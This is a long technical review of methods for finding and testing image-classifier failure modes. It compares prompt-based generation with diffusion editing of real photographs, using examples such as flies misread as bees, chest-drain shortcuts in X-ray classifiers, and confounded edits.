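The added phrase made the wrong label about 14 times more common for the cats, 497 times for the flies and 3,721 times for the crayfish. Similar errors appeared in smaller checks with other generators and with web photographs.

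The three errors probably have different causes. For crayfish in nets, the classifier also predicted "honeycomb", "window screen" and "spider web", so it seems to have labelled the net instead of the animal. The flower looks more like a misleading cue. For the Persian cats, "lynx" made up 87% of all failures on the plain prompt, and confusion with wild animals generally rose when the cat was outdoors, so "green" may just stand for grass and trees. A prompt for a Persian cat in front of a green wall would help separate the colour from the setting.

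In the 36 further cases, the ratios ranged from about 2 to 2,264. The highest was for flying robins, which the classifier labelled "hummingbird" 7.35% of the time. It labelled jeeps parked in snow "snowplow" in 17.86% of images, compared with 0.30% for jeeps in general.

### A 497-fold increase to less than 1%

The classifier labeled only about seven of 1,000 generated images of flies on flowers as "bee". For about 959, its top three predictions included the true label or a closely related one. A flower is therefore far from sufficient to cause the error, and something else in the image, perhaps a bee-like body or tight framing, must also affect whether it occurs. The ratio between the two prompts' error rates is so high because the plain prompt produced only one such mistake in about 70,000 images.

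The error's practical importance depends on how often the classifier is used on photographs of flies on flowers. If a third of a user's fly photographs include a flower, and the classifier treats real photographs like the generated ones, it would label about 2.4 in every 1,000 fly photographs "bee", almost all of them from that third. This would be a minor nuisance in an app for identifying insects. The result is more useful as a clue to what the network has learned.

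The effect also varies between classifiers. Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly test on two vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Without the flower, both had a bee rate of about 0.0002%. The flower raised it to 0.023% for one (114-fold) and to 0.0027% for the other (13.5-fold). All three networks share the weakness, but it is tiny in the last.

Measuring such rare errors takes a lot of computing power. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) point out that the fly test required 20 × 4 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Their own experiments used one NVIDIA V100 graphics card, which produced about 260 usable images an hour. At that rate, generating the 9.1 million images of plain Persian cats would take about four years.

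Most of those images are needed only to measure the ratio, which many testers don't need to know. To learn whether flowers increase bee errors at all, 2,000 images per prompt would probably be enough. They should give about 14 bee errors with the flower and none without, for which Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.0001. Wiles and colleagues ran a similar reduced test, with ten runs per prompt. Each run stopped after ten bee errors, or after 20,000 images if there had been none. The average error rate was 0.58% with the flower and 0.00% without it (p = 0.00015). A smaller test only works if the error is reasonably common in one of the two sets. Snow leopard errors are so rare for Persian cats on green backgrounds that even 20,000 images would probably contain none.

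### The cause that the search missed

Snow is an obvious attribute to test because snow leopards often appear in it. When Wiles and colleagues added "it is walking in the snow" to the prompt by hand, the classifier labeled 0.016% of the Persian cats as snow leopards, five times the rate for the green background and about 70 times the baseline. The overall failure rate rose to 8.15%.

The pipeline missed snow because it describes only failures that the plain prompt produces, and that prompt rarely puts a Persian cat in snow. If one in 1,000 baseline images showed the cat in snow, and those images caused errors at the 0.016% rate, they would account for about 7% of the snow leopard errors, or one or two of the 20 that the researchers collected. A caption written to fit a whole cluster could easily leave out the snow.

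In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) measured how rarely a plain prompt produces some kinds of image. They generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images, compared with 1% in a perfectly even spread.

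Plain prompts can also make a rare attribute appear too often. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 generated images of crayfish and found nine blue ones, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is blue. Researchers who search such images for model errors could end up working on a problem that hardly ever occurs.

The green background passed its test because it raised the error rate. But the test compared it only with the plain prompt, so it could not show whether another attribute would explain the errors better. To find out, someone would have to think of another attribute and generate images of it.

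### Choosing which combinations to generate

One way to avoid depending on the plain prompt is to list attributes in advance and request images with each one. But some errors occur only when several attributes appear together, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

Metzen and colleagues looked for prompts that made classifiers mislabel minivans. They varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They chose 1,230 of these so that every set of values for any three attributes appeared at least once, and tested each with 16 images. One prompt they found was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", for which VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the images "snowplow".

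For a vision transformer, changing one attribute at a time did not produce the error, but changing them all together led the model to label 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in front of snowy forests, while a view from behind hides whether there is a plow at the front. Testing one sentence at a time, as in the fly example, would probably have led researchers to reject every part of this explanation.

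ConvNeXt-B, a more recent network, labeled only 1% of the same images "snowplow", so few of them can have shown actual snowplows. Yet it gave that label to 6 of 16 real photographs matching the description. The sample is very small, but it suggests that generated images can understate a problem.

Le Coz and colleagues wanted to find the worst combinations without generating images for all of them. They used Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing expensive experiments one at a time. A cheap statistical model learns from the results so far and predicts which experiment is most worth running next. Their version works as follows:

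1. Generate images for ten random combinations of attributes and measure the classifier's accuracy on each.
2. Fit a model that predicts accuracy from the attributes.
3. Use it to choose the untested combination that promises the greatest improvement on the worst case found so far, which here means the largest drop in accuracy.
4. Generate images of that combination, measure the accuracy, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

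The classifier only had to decide whether an image contained a dog, and it was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet photographs. The attributes were four kinds of weather, seven locations, day or night, eight colours and three viewpoints. That gives 1,344 combinations, or 1,032 without impossible ones such as sunshine at night. Le Coz and colleagues made 50 usable images for each remaining combination with Stable Diffusion 2.1. An image counted as usable only if CLIP matched it to its own prompt better than to any of the other 1,031. Some combinations took hundreds of attempts.

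Testing every combination took about 200 hours, or 12 minutes each. The researchers then used the stored results to replay and compare different search methods. Bayesian optimization found all 103 of the worst combinations after testing roughly 300 to 400, which would take 60 to 80 hours. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates, came second. Metzen and colleagues' selection method was not much better than choosing at random.

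The predictor was Lasso, a form of linear regression that ignores attributes with little influence. It gives each attribute, such as a blue dog or a view from behind, a separate score and adds the scores together. It did well here, which suggests that the dog classifier's difficulties were mostly additive. The snowplow error was not additive, and a search with this predictor might miss a combination whose parts are harmless on their own. Le Coz and colleagues warn that an incomplete search could overlook a combination that is difficult for different reasons from the rest.

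The search is also better at finding candidates than at measuring effects. For white dogs seen from the side on a beach by day, accuracy was 98% in sunshine and 86% in rain. With 50 images of each, that is one failure in sunshine and seven in rain, and Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.06. The generator sometimes added umbrellas, so some of the rainy scenes may also have contained them.

### What current models do better

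Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022, and newer models follow prompts much more reliably. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge images that eight models generated from GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 42.5% of them right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, got 93.1%, or 96.7% with more detailed versions of the prompts.

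Longer prompts are still difficult. On a new set that combines three to ten elements per prompt, Gemini produced 84.4% of the individual elements correctly but only 31.0% of the complete scenes. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced 2.5% of the complete scenes correctly. Current models are good at drawing the right objects and fairly good at giving them the right attributes, but much weaker at numbers, spatial relations and actions. Many of these prompts are deliberately odd, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo, so "a fly on a flower" should be much easier.

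The latest models are also improving on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 very demanding prompts, such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Under strict marking, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 out of 100, the best result for a text-to-image model. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9, up from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1. Few hypotheses about classifier errors require images this precise.

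Image models that follow prompts more closely don't necessarily produce more varied images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on images from 13 models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompts contained only class names, images from newer models generally produced worse classifiers, partly because the images covered a narrower and more polished range. A plain "photograph of a fly" from a new model may therefore show fewer awkward angles and cluttered scenes than one from an older model. The baseline failure rate could then look too low, and causes like snow would be even harder to find by chance.

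### Writing a pair of prompts

For the fly, one prompt might be "a realistic close-up photograph of a housefly on a green leaf, side view". The other would replace "green leaf" with "yellow flower". Several rules help to make such a pair informative:

- Keep everything except the tested phrase identical, and use the shared words to control the rival explanations. "Housefly" is there to keep out hoverflies, and "close-up" and "side view" to fix the framing. The images still need checking, because Le Coz and colleagues found that their generator sometimes ignored the requested viewpoint.

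- Use several scenes. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes a fixed template that places each object on a plain white background under studio lighting. This removes distractions, but a result from one template may not hold elsewhere. Gardens, kitchens and window sills, each with and without the flower, would make a better test and would partly compensate for a generator's lack of variety.

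- If two attributes might work together, test them together. Four prompts can combine a housefly or a hoverfly with a leaf or a flower. If the flower causes errors only for hoverflies, the four failure rates will show it.

- Make sure the main object survives. A request for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon gave Wiles and colleagues an image with a lemon but no visible saltshaker. Metzen and colleagues gave the class word 1.5 times its normal weight in the prompt, which made their test more accurate, though higher weights damaged the images.

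- Control automatic rewriting. Many recent systems expand a short prompt before drawing it, and they could add a sunny meadow to the flower prompt and a dark forest to the leaf prompt. Rewriting does help with difficult requests: when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, Hu and colleagues saw its strict score rise from 14.9 to 33.0. A tester can get the benefit safely by expanding one prompt, changing only the tested phrase in the expanded text and turning off any further rewriting.

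- Generate a few dozen images and look at them before paying for thousands. For a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night, Le Coz and colleagues got mostly cartoons. Replacing "raining" with "snowing" made the cartoon style disappear, so a comparison of the two would have tested much more than the weather.

- Apply the same checks to both sets. *SafeFix* (2025), a method for repairing classifiers with generated training images, uses a vision-language model to ask whether each image shows the requested attribute and still shows the right class. For a pair of prompts, the check should also confirm that the attribute is absent from the other set.

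- Have a person look at some of the rejected images. GenEval's automatic checker, which relies on CLIP and an object detector, scored Gemini 17.7 points lower than people did, so such tools can reject many good images. If a filter tends to discard flies that are hard to recognise, it will also discard many of the classifier's errors.

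## Editing real photographs

If a tester edits a photograph to replace the leaf under a fly with a flower, both versions show the same insect from the same angle, so hoverflies and close-ups can't be more common among the flower images than among the leaf images. The originals also have the blur and clutter of real photographs, which images generated from a plain prompt may lack.

The advantage disappears if the editor also alters the fly, and more photographs won't help if it alters every fly in the same way. The two versions also differ because only the edited one has gone through a generative model. A tester can only edit the photographs available, which may include few houseflies, or none at night.

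### How diffusion editing works

Most recent image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. During training, a program adds random noise to images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict that noise. After t steps, an image x₀ has become

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is the noise and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. A caption steers the process because the network predicts slightly different noise for "a fly on a leaf" than for "a fly on a flower".

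Generators usually exaggerate the caption's influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the generator combines them:

guided prediction = ε(no caption) + w · [ε(caption) − ε(no caption)]

A weight w above 1 makes the image fit the caption more closely, but it can also strengthen whatever else the network associates with the caption, such as a close-up view for the flower.

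Editing a photograph this way first requires noise from which the generator would produce that photograph. DDIM inversion finds this noise by running a version of the generation process without randomness backwards, from photograph to noise. Running it forwards again with a changed caption gives the edited image. However, small errors build up, and parts of the picture unrelated to the edit can move or change shape.

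Several refinements reduce this drift. Null-text inversion adjusts the network's representation of the empty caption at each step, until generating with the original caption closely reproduces the photograph. Prompt-to-prompt editing reuses the network's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to each other and to the words, so the new image keeps the old layout. DDPM inversion makes a separate noisy copy of the photograph for every step and stores the correction needed to get from each copy to the next. Applying the same corrections under a new caption preserves the photograph's structure better than DDIM inversion does.

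Another technique, inpainting, changes only a chosen area of the picture. The tester marks the flower with a mask, and the generator fills the masked area with noise, then removes the noise to produce content that fits the prompt and the surroundings. The rest of the picture can stay as it was, but then any shadow the old flower cast outside the mask also remains.

Instruction-following editors take a photograph and a request such as "replace the flower with a leaf". Developers train them on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, so the user needs neither a caption nor a mask. This makes them the easiest editors to use, but the request alone doesn't restrict which pixels the editor may change.

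### LANCE: changing one part of a caption

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the test by editing photographs through their captions:

1. The captioning model BLIP-2 describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption, which can be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the kind of picture (a photo might become a painting).
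3. A text filter discards changes that are too close in meaning to the class name or to the words they replace.
4. Stable Diffusion regenerates the photograph under the new caption, using null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt editing.
5. An image filter discards edits that don't match the change in the caption.
6. The classifier labels the originals and the edited images.

The language model was LLaMA-7B, which the researchers trained for this task on about 600 caption changes written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The image filter relies on CLIP's numerical representations. It measures how the image moved in CLIP's space, measures how the caption moved, and checks whether the two point in a similar direction:

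direction score = cos(edited image − original image, new caption − old caption)

The same score helps set how many steps reuse the original attention maps. Large changes, such as a new background, need fewer of these steps, so the editor preserves less of the original image.

Prabhu and colleagues tested 15 ImageNet classes, including dog sled, howler monkey and seat belt, for which classifiers tend to rely heavily on context. Their final set had 781 edited images. As a control, they regenerated the photographs with their original captions. They also tested a simpler alternative to LANCE, replacing one caption word at random. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

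| Classifier | Original photographs | Original caption | Random word changed | One aspect changed (LANCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Regenerating the photographs did almost no harm, so the drops of 4 to 8 points in the last column probably come from the changed captions. But some edits removed the object the classifier was supposed to find. For example, one edit turned the typewriter in a "space bar" photograph into a stapler. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If 5% of all edited images had lost their object, that alone could explain about 4 points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop.

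The estimate of the drop is also imprecise. For ResNet-50, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 10 points if the original and edited images are treated as independent sets. Prabhu and colleagues compared the average over all edited images with the average over all originals, so a photograph with several surviving edits counted more than one with none. They could have used the pairing by comparing each photograph with its own edits.

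To find out which kinds of change mattered most, they measured how far each edit moved the classifier's confidence in the right class, up or down. Background changes had the largest effect, followed by changes in the kind of picture. An edit that helps the classifier can also count as high sensitivity on this measure. For example, removing the snow from a playground raised confidence in the correct answer, "horizontal bar", from 14% to 68%. Background edits also got the lowest ratings for carrying out the request, 3.3 out of 5, partly because they sometimes altered the wrong area. The ranking therefore depends on the image editor as well as the classifiers.

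Grouping similar edits produced more specific hypotheses. Replacing "car" with "bus" changed the classifier's confidence in "seat belt" by an average of 31 points. In another case, the editor turned the huskies pulling a sled into schnauzers, and the classifier's answer changed from "dogsled" to "standard schnauzer". Prabhu and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies on the dogs' breed to recognise a dog sled. That may be true, but the edited picture does contain schnauzers. A fairer test would accept either label, or check whether "dogsled" remained among the top few guesses.

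### Why a caption was not enough for X-rays

In medicine, an edit that makes an unrequested change can defeat the purpose of the test. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a classifier was detecting pneumothorax (air leaking in around a lung and making it collapse) or the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Images showing a drain but no pneumothorax would be the obvious test, but they made up only 1% of the dataset.

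They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and tried LANCE's method of editing an image by changing its caption. When they asked for an X-ray with no acute disease, the editor removed the pneumothorax, but in one example it also removed the drain. The diffusion model was trained on hospital records similar to the classifier's. In those records, drains mostly appear in patients who are ill, so an X-ray that fits the caption "no acute disease" will usually have no drain.

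The researchers also tested models that trace the outline of the lungs. They wanted to add signs of disease to healthy X-rays and reuse the existing outlines as the correct answers, which works only if the lungs keep their shape. LANCE's method changed that shape. The caption influences every part of the image at every step, and a phrase like "moderate pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) doesn't specify where the lungs should end. The border can therefore move when the editor regenerates the whole chest to fit the phrase.

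Pérez-García and colleagues measured the damage by having a robust model trace the lungs after each edit and comparing its outlines with the original ones. They used the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. Unedited X-rays scored 95.5. After caption-based edits that added fluid, the score was 78.9 with DDIM inversion and 80.1 with DDPM inversion, so better inversion alone hardly helped.

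DiffEdit confines the edit to a mask, which it computes by marking where the diffusion model's predictions under the old and new captions differ. This also fails if the model associates drains with pneumothorax, because removing the word "pneumothorax" then changes the predictions around the drain, and the mask includes it.

The automatic masks matched experts' outlines of the pneumothorax with a Dice score of only 18.4. Even when the researchers used the correct outline to tune the settings for each image, the score was 33.8. Because DiffEdit could not change anything outside the mask's hard boundary, adding a patch of diseased lung next to the heart left a dark gap between the two.

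### Separate masks for editing and keeping

Pérez-García and colleagues solved both problems by using two masks. The edit mask marks what should change, here the pneumothorax, and the keep mask marks what must stay, here the drain. Anything outside both masks may adjust so that the picture fits together. After a DDPM inversion of the original, each step works as follows:

1. Inside the edit mask, apply the caption with strong guidance (w = 15).
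2. Everywhere else, remove noise without any caption.
3. Inside the keep mask, undo the result and put back the stored noisy copy of the original.

In symbols, with masks that are 1 inside and 0 outside, the first two operations are

ε = m_edit · ε(guided) + (1 − m_edit) · ε(no caption)

and the third is

xₜ₋₁ = m_keep · x(stored) + (1 − m_keep) · x(new)

The caption can no longer change the drain directly, and the third operation reverses any indirect change. With this method and DDPM inversion, the lung-outline score after adding fluid was 93.9, close to the score of 95.5 for the unedited X-rays. With DDIM inversion it was only 86.2, so the masks and the better inversion were both necessary.

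The method assumes that the features it separates mostly occupy different parts of the image. This is usually true of a drain and a pocket of air, or of a fly and the petals around it, but less so where the fly's legs overlap the stamens. The masks also act on a compressed version of the image, in which each cell represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Fine details at a mask's edge can therefore change, and the protected area still has to be decompressed.

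### The X-ray stress tests

For each test, the researchers compared a model that they expected to fail with one trained on more suitable data. The first two tests concerned classifiers:

| Condition and training data | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, with ill and healthy patients from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, with both groups from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
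| Pneumothorax, with few drains in healthy lungs | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, with training to outline pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

In the COVID-19 test, the editor removed signs of the disease but left the markers and framing typical of the source. All 2,774 edited images should have been classified as negative, but the first classifier still labelled about 94% of them positive because it had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from.

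The second classifier classified 76% of the same images as negative, which is evidence that the editor did remove the disease. That figure is not directly comparable with the classifier's score on the real test set, which contained both positive and negative cases.

The pneumothorax test used about 630 edited images, whereas the real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. The first classifier's accuracy of 17.9% strongly suggests it was detecting drains. The better-trained classifier also lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to the classifier still relying somewhat on drains, though imperfect edits could explain part of the drop.

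The results for lung outlines are less dramatic. The model trained mostly on healthy lungs scored 97.4 on real X-rays, 93.8 after the editor added fluid, 85.9 with a dense patch of diseased lung and 85.0 with a pacemaker. The model trained on more varied patients scored 95.5 on real X-rays and 93.9, 88.1 and 87.3 after the same edits. Adding a pacemaker lowered the first model's score by 12.4 points and the second's by 8.2. Only the difference of about 4 points clearly reflects the narrower training. The rest of each drop may come from the difficulty of the task or from flaws in the edits.

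RadEdit can't make every kind of test image. Enlarging the heart, for example, would change the correct lung outline, so the original outline would no longer be right for the edited image. Someone also has to suspect the cause in advance and supply the masks. Masks for X-rays require experts, but for everyday photographs current segmentation models can draw a mask from an object's name.

### What current editors leave alone

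Companies now advertise precise editing. Ideogram says its 4.6 model makes edits that "leave the rest of the image untouched". OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promises greater precision and more consistent characters and products. Independent tests of slightly older editors show that unrequested changes were still common in 2026.

*PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image editors on 1,920 tasks with exactly one correct result, such as recolouring a triangle or removing the smallest circle. It divided the number of pixels that changed noticeably by the number that should have changed. The typical ratio was between 1 and 8, depending on the editor, for targets covering at least 6% of the image, and between 50 and 1,400 for targets covering less than 0.1%. For a target covering just under 0.1%, a ratio of 1,000 means the editor changed nearly the whole image.

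These pictures were flat shapes on plain or striped backgrounds, and a faint tint over the whole canvas counts as a change to every pixel. A classifier might ignore that tint but react to a redrawn wing that covers very few pixels. The ratios are a reason to distrust small edits in general, but we can't tell from them how often an edited image of a fly would be unusable.

The study also shows that removing a shape is more reliable than recolouring, moving or resizing one. Its main score divides the number of correctly edited pixels by the number that either should have changed or changed wrongly. The best scores were 50.6% for removal, 30.4% for recolouring, 17.5% for moving and 7.8% for resizing. GPT-Image-2 scored highest on removal, moving and resizing, and Google's Nano Banana 2 scored highest on recolouring.

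Editors also tend to change parts of a photograph that the instructions don't mention. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes how Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor from Alibaba, noticeably changed the appearance of a fox and a woman when asked to edit something else. The paper's method reduces such changes by first working out where the edit belongs. A rival method also reduced them, but it made the editor follow instructions less well, so a tester who demands perfect preservation may get more edits that lack the attribute. In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated 12 editors on how well they preserved important features of the source images, and GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image scored highest.

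Unrequested changes also accumulate when an image is edited repeatedly. *ACEdit* (2026) put images through chains of ten edits and had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the final image preserved what the edits were not meant to change. The unmodified editor scored 3.03, and a version designed for long chains scored 3.85. A tester who needs a fly on a flower, on a leaf and on a window pane should therefore make each image from the original photograph, instead of turning the flower into a leaf and then the leaf into a pane.

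A mask lets researchers check the areas inside and outside it separately. *Agent Banana* (2026) warns that similarity scores for the whole image penalise the requested change as much as any damage. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) used FLUX.2 Max and Nano Banana Pro to test whether vision-language models give explanations that fit the image. Its program finds and outlines the target object, then accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% outside did. Edits that fail get one retry, and about a fifth of them then pass.

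Swapping the editor made little difference to the average results. One tested model scored an average of 0.61 with Nano Banana Pro and 0.60 with FLUX.2 Max. When a different language model did the judging, the averages were 0.53 and 0.54. However, the 30% limit would still allow an individual picture in which a quarter of the background had changed. For the fly test, a strict limit on changes to the insect would be more useful than a loose one on the whole background.

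Even a well-confined edit can leave traces. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only on images with erased lesions reported 43% of intact lesions as absent when a different tool had retouched another part of the image. This is one reason to include a null edit, as *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does with Qwen-Image-Edit.

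### Switching concepts on and off

Some diffusion methods replace the caption with a list of named concepts. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built a face editor that estimates concepts such as "smiling" and "young" at each denoising step. The user sets one concept to a new value, and the editor removes noise to match it. At every step, the editor also recomputes a mask of the areas most relevant to the change and pulls the rest of the image back towards the original.

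When adding smiles, this editor changed pixels by an average of 0.0156, 31% less than the 0.0227 for an earlier diffusion method. It succeeded on 97.9% of faces, compared with 99.8% for the earlier method. A face-recognition model matched the edited face to the original in 94.5% of cases for this editor and 95.1% for the earlier method, so the smaller pixel changes did not make people more recognisable.

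The editor has a more serious limitation for testing causes. When Oueslati and colleagues asked it for beards on women's faces, a combination that is rare in the training photographs, it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, against 74.8% for the earlier method. A tester often needs such rare combinations to find out which of two features affects the classifier, though Oueslati and colleagues regard the low rate as a strength because the images stay plausible. An insect editor built this way might do well at putting bees on flowers but fail to put a housefly on one.

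### Choosing between generation, masks and instructions

The best method depends mainly on where the attribute is in the picture and what else it should affect.

| Attribute | First choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Masked edit that keeps the object and fills in the rest | The light on the object doesn't suit the new scene |
| Co-occurring object | Masked edit, with the main object in a keep mask | Damage where the two objects touch |
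| Colour or texture of the object | Instruction edit | The object turns into something else |
| Size, position or pose of the object | New generation | Other details vary between the two sets |
| Lighting | Instruction edit of the whole image | Shapes and materials change along with the light |

When an edit changes the background, a mask around the main object protects the part of the picture that determines the correct label. Generating a new image works better when the setting should also affect the object's behaviour. For instance, a fly on a window pane may sit vertically and show its underside, so pasting in a fly photographed from above would look odd.

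Editing works best for co-occurring objects, especially for removing them. The edit mask should extend a little beyond the object. In *ConserveEdit*'s (2026) example, replacing a lamp should also change its shadow and reflection, but not a face elsewhere in the picture. An instruction editor is a reasonable substitute when drawing masks would take too long, provided someone compares the main object before and after the edit.

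Properties of the object itself are harder to change, because the edit alters what the classifier must recognise. A keep mask can't protect the fly if the hypothesis is about its hair. Instruction editors can change the fly's colour or texture, but someone who knows insects should confirm that the result is still a fly. For simple changes of colour, size or position, ordinary image software may be more exact than any generative model. It can shrink a fly by exactly 20%, and the generative editor then only has to fill the gap around it.

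Lighting affects nearly every pixel, so masks help little when editing it. Ordinary software can darken a photograph without moving anything, which is enough to test a hypothesis about brightness. Turning day into night also requires new shadows, lamps and reflections, so it needs an editing model that follows written instructions. Outlines should stay in place even when colours change, so comparing the edges in the original and edited photographs is a sensible check.

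Generating new images is also the fallback when there are no suitable photographs or most edits fail. If it is unclear whether to edit or generate, researchers can run a small pilot in which they edit 30 photographs, generate 30 pairs of images, and count how many in each group show the requested attribute with the main object intact.

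## Detecting changes other than the intended one

An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates that Stable Diffusion generated when Vendrow and colleagues asked it for "a photo of a plate in the grass". Most of these errors seem to have come from the plates looking unlike ImageNet's, rather than from the grass. When the researchers generated plates that looked more like ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it.

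The hidden cause of the errors was a lack of food on the plates. ImageNet's plates usually hold food, while Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. The researchers tested this explanation by generating empty plates in the ImageNet style, and accuracy dropped to 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The classifier's answers again suggested that emptiness caused the errors, though there were too few photos to estimate an error rate.

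The first test had found a real weakness but linked it to the wrong attribute. A developer who believed the result would have collected photographs of plates on lawns instead of the photographs of empty plates that the classifier needed.

The classifier had low accuracy on plates generated by plain Stable Diffusion, whatever setting the prompt named. Its 2% accuracy on the grass images looks like an effect of grass only when compared with its accuracy on images that resemble ImageNet. Comparing the grass images with a base set from the same generator would have exposed the problem.

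The grass may not have caused even the remaining 15-point drop. An empty plate lowers accuracy by 84 points, from 90% to 6%. If all the ImageNet-style plates without grass held food and 18% of the plates in the grass were empty, the empty plates alone would explain the drop.

### Textual Inversion

To match the plates to ImageNet, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion, which teaches an existing text-to-image model a new word from example pictures. It works as follows:

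1. Collect the dataset's own training photographs of one class, here plates.
2. Add an invented word, S, to the generator's vocabulary. The generator represents every word as a list of numbers, and the list for S is called v.
3. Add noise to one of the photographs, give the generator the prompt "a photo of a S" and let it predict the noise.
4. Adjust v so that the prediction improves, and leave the generator itself unchanged. Vendrow and colleagues repeated this for 3,000 steps per class.
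5. Put the finished word into new prompts, such as "a photo of a S in the grass".

With xₜ as the noisy photograph and ε as the noise in it, the method looks for the v that minimises the average of

‖ε − ε(xₜ, "a photo of a S")‖²

This is the same objective developers use to train the generator, except that only v can change. Vendrow and colleagues learned one word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A learned word can include details a person might never think to write down, such as the usual camera angle, the food on a plate or the subspecies of a wolf.

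However, Textual Inversion only learns a word for the object, so the generator's associations with the rest of the prompt still affect the image. A learned word for "fly" would make the base images look like ImageNet's flies, but adding "on a flower" could still produce hoverflies and close-ups.

The learned word also reflects biases and labeling errors in the dataset. If many of ImageNet's flies sit on flowers, the word may put flowers into the base images too, which would shrink the measured effect. If some of the "fly" photographs show bees, the word may produce bees. The method requires access to the generator's internals, so it doesn't work with a commercial model that only accepts prompts.

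### Why one request changes several things

A prompt for a fly on a flower also adds whatever usually appears with flowers in photographs, whereas an intervention would add the flower and change nothing else.

Let z stand for some other detail, such as the species of fly, and let r be the failure rate for a given combination. The images from the prompt measure

Σ P(z | flower) · r(flower, z)

while the intervention calls for

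Σ P(z) · r(flower, z)

where both sums run over the species. The two agree only if the generator draws the same mix of species with and without flowers. Here is an invented example in which it doesn't:

| | Errors on a flower | Errors on a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Hoverflies | 150 of 600 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Houseflies | 20 of 400 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| All flies | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |

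The failure rate is 10 points higher with the flower only because those images include more hoverflies. Within each species, the flower doesn't change the failure rate.

Unintended changes are a worse problem when the generator has learned the correlation being tested, which both it and the classifier may have picked up from web photographs. Given the prompt "a fly on a flower", the generator might draw the fly with a bee's furry body. The classifier would then label the insect "bee" because it looks like one, and the tester would wrongly attribute the error to the flower.

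### Entangled edits in 2025 and 2026

Image editors make the same kind of mistake. Much of the recent evidence comes from portraits, because face datasets label many attributes and viewers easily notice changes to a face.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, studied a blond-hair classifier trained on photographs in which hair colour and gender went together 98% of the time. An earlier editing method looks for a single direction of change that moves the classifier's score. For this classifier, that direction combined hair colour, apparent gender and makeup, so when an edit changed the classifier's answer, nobody could tell which of the three changes was responsible. The researchers' own method changes one learned feature at a time, and in their examples it could alter hair colour or sex separately.

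The side effects of an edit can follow patterns in the training data. When Oueslati and colleagues used their face editor to make a person male, it removed makeup but kept long hair, which was a weaker sign of gender because their dataset included men with long hair. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an earlier editor that put dark patches on some women's chins when it made them look older, apparently because older men in the data more often had beards. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), when an earlier editor gave a man bangs, it also added traces of makeup and altered his face.

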